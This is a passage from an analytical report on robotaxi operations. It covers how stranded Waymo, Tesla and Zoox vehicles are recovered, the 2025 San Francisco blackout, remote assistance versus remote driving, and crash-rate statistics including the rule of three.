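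Collisions often require a visit too. According to Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025), a car turns off its automated mode after a crash and cannot turn it on again until a Tesla employee has reviewed what happened. If the airbags have deployed, nobody can drive the car.

A Level 4 car that loses its connection should still pull over by itself, but if the connection does not return, someone may have to collect it. A car with nothing wrong with it can also get stuck if the only way out is a maneuver that its automated driving system cannot perform.

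### From securing the car to returning it to service

A rescuer first has to make sure the car stays where it is. Tesla warns that a motionless car may still be in automated mode, and tells police and firefighters to block it on all sides with objects its cameras can detect, chock the wheels, and leave a door open. Waymo also recommends chocks and an open door.

Hazard lights are a less reliable guide for someone who deals with both Tesla and Waymo cars. On a Tesla, hazard lights flashing at about twice the normal rate mean that automated mode is off. A Waymo turns on its hazard lights whenever it has parked, pulled over or stopped for a long time, so they do not show that it is safe to approach.

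The rescuer then contacts the company. To reach Waymo, they can call a 24-hour hotline, scan a code on the front windows with a phone, or press buttons on the steering wheel to start a call. Waymo's remote Event Response Team confirms that the car will stay put and explains how to take control of it, while a separate roadside team travels to the scene. Tesla's staff can talk through a speaker in the car.

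Waymo and Tesla both restrict who can get in and drive their cars. A Waymo's gear selector and start button do not work in automated mode, so a remote employee has to check who is calling and then authorize manual mode. The rescuer can confirm the change by trying to shift gears. Tesla requires police and firefighters to be in uniform and ready to show identification to a camera on the car's door pillar. These checks make theft harder, but a busy phone line can keep a firefighter from moving the car.

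Tesla tells rescuers to ask its staff to move the car remotely, then to ask for permission to drive it, and to have it towed only if both fail. San Francisco's firefighters follow a similar order with robotaxis. They try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car, and take the controls if the company cannot move it remotely.

Tesla and Waymo both recommend a flatbed truck for towing. A Tesla's rear motor generates electricity when the wheels turn, which can overheat the motor and, in rare cases, start a fire. The car may roll less than 30 feet at under 3 mph, and only in a towing mode that Tesla's staff normally switch on. Waymo accepts that in an emergency rescuers may have to move a car without reaching the company, although this will probably damage the car's sensors.

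To put a Tesla back in service, the rescuer removes the chocks and tells the company that the work is finished. An employee then restarts automated mode, unless the car is damaged and needs repairs first.

When advice fails, rescuers most readily turn to driving the vehicle by hand, but a police officer cannot do this with Zoox's robotaxi because it has no steering wheel or pedals. The remaining options are another path suggestion, a tow, or any special controls the company's own crew may bring. Nalevanko told Senator Markey that the robotaxi can pull over without help, but did not explain how Zoox retrieves one that cannot move. The robotaxi can drive in either direction, so it does not have to turn around in a tight spot, but this does not help if its motors or computers have failed.

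### Two emergencies during the blackout

Some of the best records of how long a recovery can take come from the San Francisco blackout of December 20, 2025. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with state regulators, gives times for an ambulance and a fire crew that Waymo cars blocked.

| Time (p.m.) | Ambulance, near Natoma and 7th Streets | Fire, near Grant Avenue |
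|---|---|---|
| 5:14 | Dispatchers send the ambulance; a disabled Waymo stops it on the way | |
| 5:28 | City staff call Waymo's hotline and ask it to move the car | |
| 5:32 | | Dispatchers send firefighters and tell robotaxi companies to avoid the area |
| 5:36 | | The first crew arrives |
| 5:37 | | The city repeats its message to the companies |
| 5:43 | | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car that is blocking another crew |
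| 5:53 | | A dispatcher is still on hold |
| 5:55 | City staff call again to ask when Waymo's field team will arrive | |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. City staff were still asking about the field team 27 minutes after their first call, and the filing does not record who moved the car. On Grant Avenue, the city had spent ten minutes trying to reach Waymo, so even a nearby crew might not have known it was needed.

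Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes. One employee spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the streets, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). On June 8, 2025, dispatchers had already made five calls to the hotline without an effective response, and Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor.

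An earlier recovery on Interstate 280, south of San Francisco, is a fuller example of remote staff handing a car over to a police officer. On August 30, 2025, a grass fire closed the freeway. The Almanac, a local newspaper, reports that a Waymo car tried to drive along the shoulder, then had to reverse out of the way of other cars that were using it to get back to the nearest exit.

A Waymo employee called 911 to say that the police had made drivers go back the way they came, which the Waymo could not do. The employee asked for an officer to drive the car away and for help getting its passenger a ride, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis*. An officer phoned Waymo, got permission to drive the car, and drove it off the freeway against the normal direction of traffic. Mountain View Voice reports that he left the car in a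 park-and-ride lot, where a private tow truck later collected it.

The car needed a driver because the police had temporarily reversed the rules of the road and Waymo's remote staff could only give advice. Nothing suggests that the car was broken.

### Who does the work

Waymo has a roadside team, but others do much of the work. During the blackout, San Francisco's tow companies received many requests to collect its cars, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance*, which draws on Washington Post reporting. Jalopnik reports that closing a door pays $20 and that Waymo does not give rescuers the car's exact location. If the round trip, including finding the car, takes 40 minutes, the job pays $30 an hour before fuel and vehicle costs.

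Contractors also work at Waymo's depots, where recovered cars may end up. For *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a contractor in the lowest of several job grades who managed zones of a parking lot.

Police officers and firefighters also recover stranded vehicles, at public expense. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and a police officer got in and drove the car out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). TechCrunch identified at least six cases in which first responders had to move Waymo's cars.

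The most complete count of recoveries comes from the blackout, although sources disagree on some details. Waymo (2026) told state regulators that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96% of those stops, the car drove on by itself. People retrieved the car in the remaining cases, which numbered at least 63 according to SFCTA. That is about one in 13 cars, if none was retrieved twice.

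SFCTA writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that appears to be the number of stops. Each car made nearly two such stops on average. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops, and that some of the cars its crews retrieved had parked out of the way of traffic. The number of retrievals therefore doesn't show how many lanes were blocked.

Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved during the blackout. The city's transport agency found at least four such incidents and considers even this a serious undercount, because emergency workers had more urgent work than filing reports. The agency's count is probably too low. In one of its examples, the first firefighters to reach the burning substation that caused the blackout had to spend time moving a Waymo so that other crews could get in.

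Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, complained in testimony that police and firefighters were having to move stranded cars themselves, Futurism reports. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo agreed with officials that it relied too much on first responders. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, first responders in San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" automated vehicles.

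The argument has some merit. Police have long helped clear broken-down cars, but an ordinary driver can usually move a working car when an officer tells them to. A robotaxi company saves the cost of a driver, while the officer may have to do part of the driver's job.

Training can make this work quicker and safer, though it does not prevent delays when nobody answers a hotline. Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 first responders in person, at over 150 agencies. According to EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews, Waymo has also launched a free online course with an association of state highway safety offices, and the course is open to tow operators as well.

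### How long recoveries take

In August 2023, Waymo told California regulators that it had retrieved cars 58 times in the first half of that year and took ten minutes on average. It then had about 100 cars on San Francisco's streets at any given time. That average is a poor guide to retrieval times on a busy night with hundreds of cars in trouble, or on a freeway. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that stayed on a highway on-ramp for 45 minutes, where several other cars had to swerve around it, before a tow truck removed it.

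Outsiders have struggled to get better figures. When regulators asked in 2023 how often driverless cars stopped unexpectedly in San Francisco, the City and County of San Francisco replied in *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) that it did not know because the companies did not disclose it. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* has since changed the details that companies must report to the state about each "stoppage event," which the commission defines as a stop of two minutes or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help.

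The public still sees little of this information. Axios reported that Waymo at first refused to say how many cars had stalled in the blackout, citing trade secrets. The company released its totals three weeks later, but it continues to claim confidentiality for its regular reports, and at the March hearing it declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. The totals show how many retrievals took place that day, but not how long a typical one took.

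### Duties to clear the road

Police in California can have any vehicle towed if it is obstructing traffic, with or without a driver. Under Assembly Bill 1777, the state law that also introduced notices for driverless cars' traffic violations, emergency officials can send a driverless car company a message that marks out an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. This requirement took effect in July 2026.

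The duty should keep more working cars away from a fire, but a car that has lost power cannot respond to the instruction. The duty also could have done little to help the car on Interstate 280, which needed to leave but had no route out that its ADS could take.

Tesla offers a similar service in its plan for first responders. If an official calls to report a closed road, the company keeps its robotaxis at least 1,000 feet away for about an hour, or longer on request.

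In its filing, San Francisco's transport agency asks the state to require emergency plans that match the size of each company's fleet, joint exercises with the city, and data on the number, length and location of stoppages. Waymo told the same regulators that the blackout raised no safety issue that needed new rules. The company had already added an alert for a sudden rise in questions about dark traffic lights, and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power.

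Those changes address the cause of the December requests, but not every cause of a mass stranding. The cars in the Presidio were stuck in heavy traffic, and in November 2026 several Waymos stalled in flooded streets, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). The city's request for general emergency plans therefore seems more justified than Waymo suggested in its reply. After the July gridlock, Mayor Lurie also began asking members of Congress for tougher regulation.

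### Waiting for a crew or driving remotely

Tesla defends remote driving as a way to avoid waiting for "a first responder or Tesla field representative," in Steakley's words. Companies that let remote staff give only advice will probably have to send people out more often, because those staff cannot drive a working car out of a place that its ADS cannot leave.

Remote driving could plausibly have helped on Interstate 280, where the car worked and the officer only had to steer it to an exit, but not with an open door, a flat tire or an empty battery. Even Tesla's plan includes manual driving and towing as backups.

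The time saved depends on how many strandings are of the first sort. If remote drivers can move a share *p* of stranded cars in *R* minutes, and a crew takes *T* minutes, remote driving saves an average of

*p*(*T* − *R*)

minutes per stranding. With half the cars movable, five minutes for a remote driver and 30 for a crew, the saving is 12.5 minutes. If only one car in ten is movable, it falls to 2.5 minutes. A company has to weigh that saving against the risk of a crash while someone drives the car remotely, which has happened to Tesla at least five times.

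An emergency like the blackout would also strain remote driving. At five minutes per car, moving the 63 cars that people retrieved would have taken one remote driver more than five hours, or a team of ten about half an hour. Neither remote drivers nor remote assistants could have helped if the mobile network had failed along with the power.

Published data do not test Tesla's argument. Tesla has not disclosed how many field visits its remote operators have avoided, and some of its cars have carried safety monitors, who could close an open door on the spot. Waymo's blackout figures do not separate working cars from broken ones. A fair test would compare similar strandings at both companies and record the cause, how long it took to clear the road, and any damage done in the process. California's stoppage reports could supply some of this information for Waymo, but they do not cover Tesla's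 robotaxis in Texas.

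## Which safety claims each model supports

A company that uses remote assistants claims that its vehicle is safe even if help comes late or never, and that the vehicle filters out the assistants' mistakes. A company that uses remote drivers claims that a trained person at a desk drives at least as safely as someone in the car would, and that the car stops safely if the connection fails.

How much an advisory company has to prove depends on whether its vehicle needs timely remote help to operate safely. DGITM writes that if an automated vehicle relies on remote intervention to operate safely, the safety demonstration for the whole system must include that intervention. A company that can show its vehicle never needs timely help has good reason to leave response times out of its safety argument, but it still has to guard against wrong answers from its remote assistants.

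| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Public evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle is safe without timely help | Tests in which nobody answers, for every kind of situation that triggers a request | Company descriptions of the design |
| The vehicle filters out human mistakes | The share of deliberately wrong answers that the ADS blocks, for each type of question | Company descriptions, and an apparent failure in Austin |
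| A remote driver is at least as safe as a driver in the car | Crashes per remotely driven mile, compared with in-car driving on similar streets | Studies of training, without a crash rate |
| The car stops safely if the connection fails | The number of lost connections and the outcome of each stop | Simulations and company descriptions |

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has by far the best crash data of any company that uses either model. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. On its safety data page, Waymo compares their crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

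| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |

Chance is a poor explanation for the gap, even though three serious crashes is a small number. If Waymo had been lucky and its true average over that distance were nine, that would still be about 85% below the human figure.

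Waymo counts the crashes it must report to NHTSA, regardless of fault. The human-driver figures come from police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties, and Waymo gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to account for the about 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. The comparison covers surface streets but not freeways.

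Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its car, which matters especially when the car has stopped to wait for help. The count includes a crash in which a driver rear-ends a waiting robotaxi, but not one in which the driver swerves around it and hits someone else. Police data also leave out untouched vehicles, so the same rule applies to robotaxis and human drivers, although human drivers rarely stop in a traffic lane to wait for guidance.

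Front-to-rear crashes account for 88 of Waymo's injury crashes, nearly half. They also show the smallest improvement, 48%, of any crash type for which Waymo gives a percentage. The data do not show how many of the Waymo cars in these crashes were waiting for a remote assistant.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached a similar conclusion by another method. The researchers read the companies' descriptions of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They found 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60 to 75%).

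The size of the benefit depends heavily on the human benchmark. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and for its concentration in dense neighborhoods, whereas Teoh and colleagues used police reports from the wider urban area without either adjustment. Waymo's injury crash rate was about 76% lower than the human rate by Teoh and colleagues' method and is 90% lower by its own. When they included crashes without injuries, the difference in San Francisco shrank to 35%. Waymo's rate is lower in each comparison, but anyone quoting a single percentage should say which benchmark it uses.

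Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures, because they have nobody inside to hurt. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had no passenger for nearly half of their California miles in the third quarter of 2026. Of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty Waymo. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This makes it unlikely that empty cars explain most of the difference.

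The average human driver is also a low bar in one respect, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues write that a crash rate below this average does not by itself make a driverless service safe. Waymo agrees that its crash record does not determine whether its cars are safe enough, and says it makes that judgment before releasing each version.

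### What the record shows about the ADS alone

Waymo's cars drove all of those miles with remote assistants available, so the record measures the cars and the assistants together. Let *u* be the rate of injury crashes that the ADS would have with no human help, *a* the rate of crashes that assistants prevent, and *b* the rate of crashes that they cause. The record gives only the result:

*r* = *u* − *a* + *b*

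Waymo's *r* is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. This rate could be low because the ADS is very safe on its own, or because assistants prevent many crashes. If assistants prevent one more injury crash a week than they cause, and Waymo drives four million miles a week, then *a* − *b* is 0.25 per million miles and *u* is 0.92. Without assistants, the ADS would then have 37% more injury crashes than the service has now.

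The crash record roughly limits how much of the ADS's safety could be due to the assistants. For the unaided ADS to be as bad as Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77, assistants would have to prevent about 12 more injury crashes a week than they cause. That is hard to believe, because they answer occasional questions and do not watch the road for hazards. Without help, the ADS would probably still be safer than the average human driver, but the crash record cannot show that it would be as safe as it is with help.

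Waymo calls remote assistance "part of the reason Waymo has been able to scale its operations safely." This seems to conflict with the claim that the vehicle is safe without timely help, although Waymo may only mean that assistants let the service grow without its vehicles blocking more streets.

Crash rates also exclude harms such as blocked streets. Neither the Waymo that delayed an ambulance during the San Francisco blackout nor the car that passed the school bus in Austin added to the crash count. If Waymo removed its assistants, more cars would probably stop and stay stopped, which would increase the harm to everyone else on the road but might barely change Waymo's crash rate.

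Federal data cannot be used to separate the ADS's performance from that of remote staff either. The form's field for operator type does not distinguish remote driving from remote assistance. Teoh and colleagues found that all the crashes with only a remote operator in that field were Cruise's. Waymo entered "none" for its driverless cars, although it also used remote assistants. Comparing the two groups to measure the effect of remote staff would therefore mostly mean comparing Cruise with Waymo. Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA record who or what was driving immediately before impact, and that it separate direct control from assistance.

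Waymo could test the claim more directly by replaying its logged requests in simulation without an assistant's answer and counting how often the car stops safely, finds its own way, or does something unsafe. The test would have to include difficult requests, because those the ADS resolved before anyone replied are probably easier, and good results on them alone would overstate how well the system performs without help.

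### What TÜV SÜD audited

Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD had carried out two separate audits. One found that the remote assistance program followed AVSC's 2023 best practice. That audit covered training, daily practice and, according to McNamara, cybersecurity. It also considered whether the agents were assisting or driving.

This is good evidence that Waymo's agents do not routinely drive. The best practice excludes real-time driving, so a program built around remote drivers could not have followed it.

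The audit is weaker evidence of how well the agents do their work. According to AVSC, the best practice describes a high-level process and gives examples of what might trigger a request and what data might help answer it. Checking that agents follow this process does not show how often their answers are right. For example, an auditor can confirm that every agent passes a test before answering live requests without learning whether they are wrong once in fifty answers or once in five thousand. McNamara writes that Waymo measures its agents' correctness and handling time, so the company should have these figures.

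The agent in Austin gave the wrong answer about two months after Waymo announced the audit. People in a well-run program still make errors, so this one does not mean the auditors made a mistake. It does show why a company needs evidence about errors as well as procedures. The auditors could not have used AVSC's training guidance, which came out only in August 2026.

The other audit covered Waymo's safety case program. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. TÜV SÜD examined how Waymo writes the claims in its safety case, finds evidence for them and manages the process. It also interviewed staff to check that they followed the policies. TÜV SÜD found that the program met AVSC's guidance on safety cases and the international standard ISO 15026-2.

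That audit should make it less likely that Waymo carelessly left a claim unsupported. But an audit of how a company assembles its evidence doesn't repeat the company's tests. As Waymo describes them, neither audit measured how the cars behave when no remote assistant answers or how many wrong answers the cars reject.

### Vay's drivers cannot speed or drive drunk

Vay's safety argument is mostly about the causes of crashes. Its chief executive has said that its remote drivers cannot speed, and told 105.7 Maxima that drunk driving is not a problem because the drivers work in one central place.

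Both claims are plausible within limits. Software can prevent a car from exceeding a set speed, but a single fleet-wide cap would not stop someone from driving at 25 mph through a 15 mph zone. To prevent that, the software would need the speed limit for every street. Even then, a driver could obey the posted limit and still go too fast for a wet road or a crowded crossing.

Routine testing would be stronger evidence that remote drivers are sober than supervision alone. Waymo randomly tests 45% of its remote staff for drugs and alcohol every three months, according to McNamara, although they do not drive the vehicles. Vay could publish a comparable figure for its remote drivers.

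Even if Vay has removed both causes completely, its crash rate may not be lower, because remote driving also adds causes of its own, such as delay and a poorer sense of speed and distance. Suppose speeding and alcohol account for a share *s* of ordinary crashes, and remote driving increases the remaining crashes by a fraction *k*. The crash rate, relative to ordinary driving, is

(1 − *s*)(1 + *k*)

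If remote driving prevents 30% of crashes (*s*), it is safer overall only if the increase in the remaining crashes (*k*) is below about 43%. If the remaining crashes increase by 20%, the overall crash rate falls by 16%, but if they increase by 60%, it rises by 12%. Nobody has published a value of *k* for Vay's service.

The safety advantage of remote driving also depends on what it is compared with. Vay could pay sober employees to deliver its cars from the driver's seat, with the same speed limiter. Those employees would not speed or drink either, so remote driving would have no advantage over them on the two causes that Vay mentions. It would cost less and require less staff travel, but its safety would depend entirely on *k*.

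The trainees in the study by Hans and Adamy made many kinds of driving errors without speeding or alcohol. They had finished a standard training program and averaged only 13 mph, but safety drivers still had to step in because trainees braked too late for signs, failed to stop as a light turned red, reacted late to other road users, or drifted out of their lane. There were 183 interventions in total, about one every 78 km.

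Practice probably did reduce interventions, but the group of trainees shrank over the study. All 25 contributed data for their first 200 km, 18 from 200 to 500 km, and 16 from 500 to 800 km. If the weaker drivers were more likely to leave, the average would have improved even if nobody had learned anything. Comparing the early and late records of the 16 who continued would show whether they improved.

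The study also cannot provide a crash rate, because the safety drivers were there to prevent crashes. Vay's remotely driven cars are always empty, so if Vay published its crashes and remotely driven miles, the fairest comparison would use damage or injuries to people outside the car.

### Experiments on remote driving and guidance

To test the remote driving claim directly, researchers would have trained drivers drive the same route in the same car, once from the driver's seat and once from a desk, in random order. Researchers have more often compared one remote method with another, which helps designers choose a method but doesn't compare remote driving with driving from inside the car.

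*Revisiting Direct Control* (2026) comes close to the right conditions because it used a full-size vehicle. Eighteen people drove it remotely around an obstacle course about 40 meters long and 10 meters wide, once with each of three visual displays. Their tasks included stopping exactly at a line, which tests whether a remote driver can judge where the front of the car is. The researchers also measured the car's average distance from a prerecorded reference path, and they chose distance so that differences in speed would not distort the result.

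Each participant tried every display, so differences between skilled and unskilled drivers should largely cancel out. But all three laps were remote, so they don't show how well the same people would have driven from inside the vehicle. Most participants were university students, with an average age of just under 24, and each spent about 45 minutes on the experiment. Trained remote drivers would probably do better on the course, but at work they would also face traffic, which the course did not have.

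*Trajectory Guidance* compared direct control with a higher-level method on a test track near Aachen, Germany. An automated taxi drove a 1.1 km loop through a mock city, stopped at a construction site it could not handle, and asked for help. An experienced operator solved the problem both ways, once with a steering wheel and pedals and once by planning a trajectory with a mouse and keyboard.

A test like this can show that a method works on a real car over a real network, but not which method is safer, because a single operator may be better at one of them and will know the construction site better the second time.

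*Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) describes a larger experiment, which used a driving simulator to test a way of guiding a vehicle despite long delays. Nine licensed drivers who had never driven remotely under delay each completed 11 tasks three times, for a total of 297 runs. They were asked to finish as quickly as they could, and the researchers measured completion time, deviation from the path and steering effort.

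The rules for a valid run limit what the results can show about safety. A run did not count if the vehicle left the road for five seconds, rolled over, or averaged less than 18 km/h. Leaving out failed runs makes sense for comparing steering precision, but failures are the most important result for a safety claim. A method with a small average deviation could still roll the car over more often.

Tener and Lanir (2025), in *Guiding, not Driving*, studied commands such as "bypass from left," which the vehicle carries out itself. In a usability study, fourteen people with substantial experience of remotely operating ground vehicles tried a touchscreen prototype in three situations: a police roadblock, a merge into heavy traffic, and an obstacle in the road. The prototype consisted of 175 linked screens and animated the car's responses from simulation screenshots. No crash was possible, so the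 study provides evidence about whether experts can work with such an interface, but not about whether it prevents collisions.

Tener and Lanir argue that commands are likely to be safer than remote driving. They cite a US government figure attributing 94% of crashes to human error, along with Waymo's low crash rate. The first argument has the same problem as Vay's, because having a person give commands instead of driving removes some errors but still allows others, including wrong commands. Waymo's record is better support, but it comes from one company's ADS and is only limited evidence about a vehicle with weaker software that accepts the same commands.

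They also propose a desk that offers both methods. An operator might send a command to get the car past a fallen branch, but drive it remotely to merge into busy traffic. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) similarly argues that the choice should depend mainly on which situations the ADS cannot handle alone. This is sensible engineering, but a company that uses both methods, as Tesla does, needs the evidence for both and also has to show that its staff can switch between them safely.

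### How many crash-free miles are enough

A small fleet can go a long time without a serious crash and still not be safe. A calculation called the rule of three shows how much a clean record proves. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate of *λ* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is

*e*^(−*λn*)

Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *λ* gives 2.996/*n*, or roughly

3/*n*

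Any rate higher than this would have produced at least one crash more than 95% of the time. This rate is therefore a 95% upper limit on the true rate, which may be far lower.

Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in three of its cities through June 2026, so the rule applies to each of them. The table's first row describes a hypothetical small fleet. Its mileage is about what Vay has driven remotely so far, if each of Vay's first 100,000 trips involved three remotely driven miles, which is a guess. The row assumes no serious injuries and uses Waymo's benchmark for all its cities.

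| Fleet | Miles with no serious-injury crash | Upper limit per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small remote driving fleet (invented) | 300,000 | 10 | 0.21 |
| Waymo in Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Waymo in Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Waymo in Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |

The small fleet's clean record is compatible with a serious-crash rate nearly 50 times the human one. Even Waymo's 8.6 million miles in Atlanta are too few to rule out a rate above the human benchmark. Average human drivers would have had about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance, and about 15% of the time they would have had none by luck. In Los Angeles, they would have had about ten over Waymo's mileage there, so luck is not a reasonable explanation for Waymo's record, and its rate is very probably at least 70% lower than the human one.

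The result for Austin is borderline. The rule of three gives a one-sided limit, but Waymo reports two-sided 95% intervals, which use about 3.7 instead of 3. That raises Austin's limit to 0.175, slightly above the benchmark. Choosing these cities because they had no crashes also makes the results look a little better than they are. The total of three serious crashes in 271 million miles is more reliable evidence.

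Safety claims about more common outcomes can be tested over fewer miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so a remote driving fleet would need to drive about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show that it did better. Vay might reach that distance in about another year if it keeps adding trips at its summer 2026 pace and a typical trip is three miles, which is my guess. For serious injuries, a fleet would need about 14 million miles, or roughly 30 years at Vay's pace. Research studies cover even fewer miles. The 14 remote drivers in *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) drove 24,221.5 km, or about 15,000 miles. Even if they had no injury crashes over that distance, the true rate could be as high as 200 per million miles.

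Fatal crashes are even rarer. Teoh and colleagues found about 0.022 fatal crash involvements per million miles among human drivers, so a fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show an improvement. With one fatal crash, it would need about 215 million. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

The rule also assumes that future crash rates will resemble past ones. A new software version, a first winter with snow, or a move to faster roads can change the rate, which makes the earlier miles weaker evidence. Crashes are also not always independent. A network failure could stop a hundred remotely driven cars at once and expose them all to the same danger, and a year of good connections is little evidence of how they would handle it.

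A company should also directly test what happens when a connection fails or a remote assistant gives bad advice. The rule of three works for trials as well as miles. If a remotely driven car loses its connection in 300 realistic tests and stops without a collision every time, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1% per lost connection. Similarly, if an ADS is deliberately given 300 wrong answers about school buses and all are blocked, the upper limit on how often it would act on such an answer is about 1%. If connections fail often, 1% is still far too high, but a company can run thousands of these tests in simulation before it has driven enough miles to learn anything from its crash rate.
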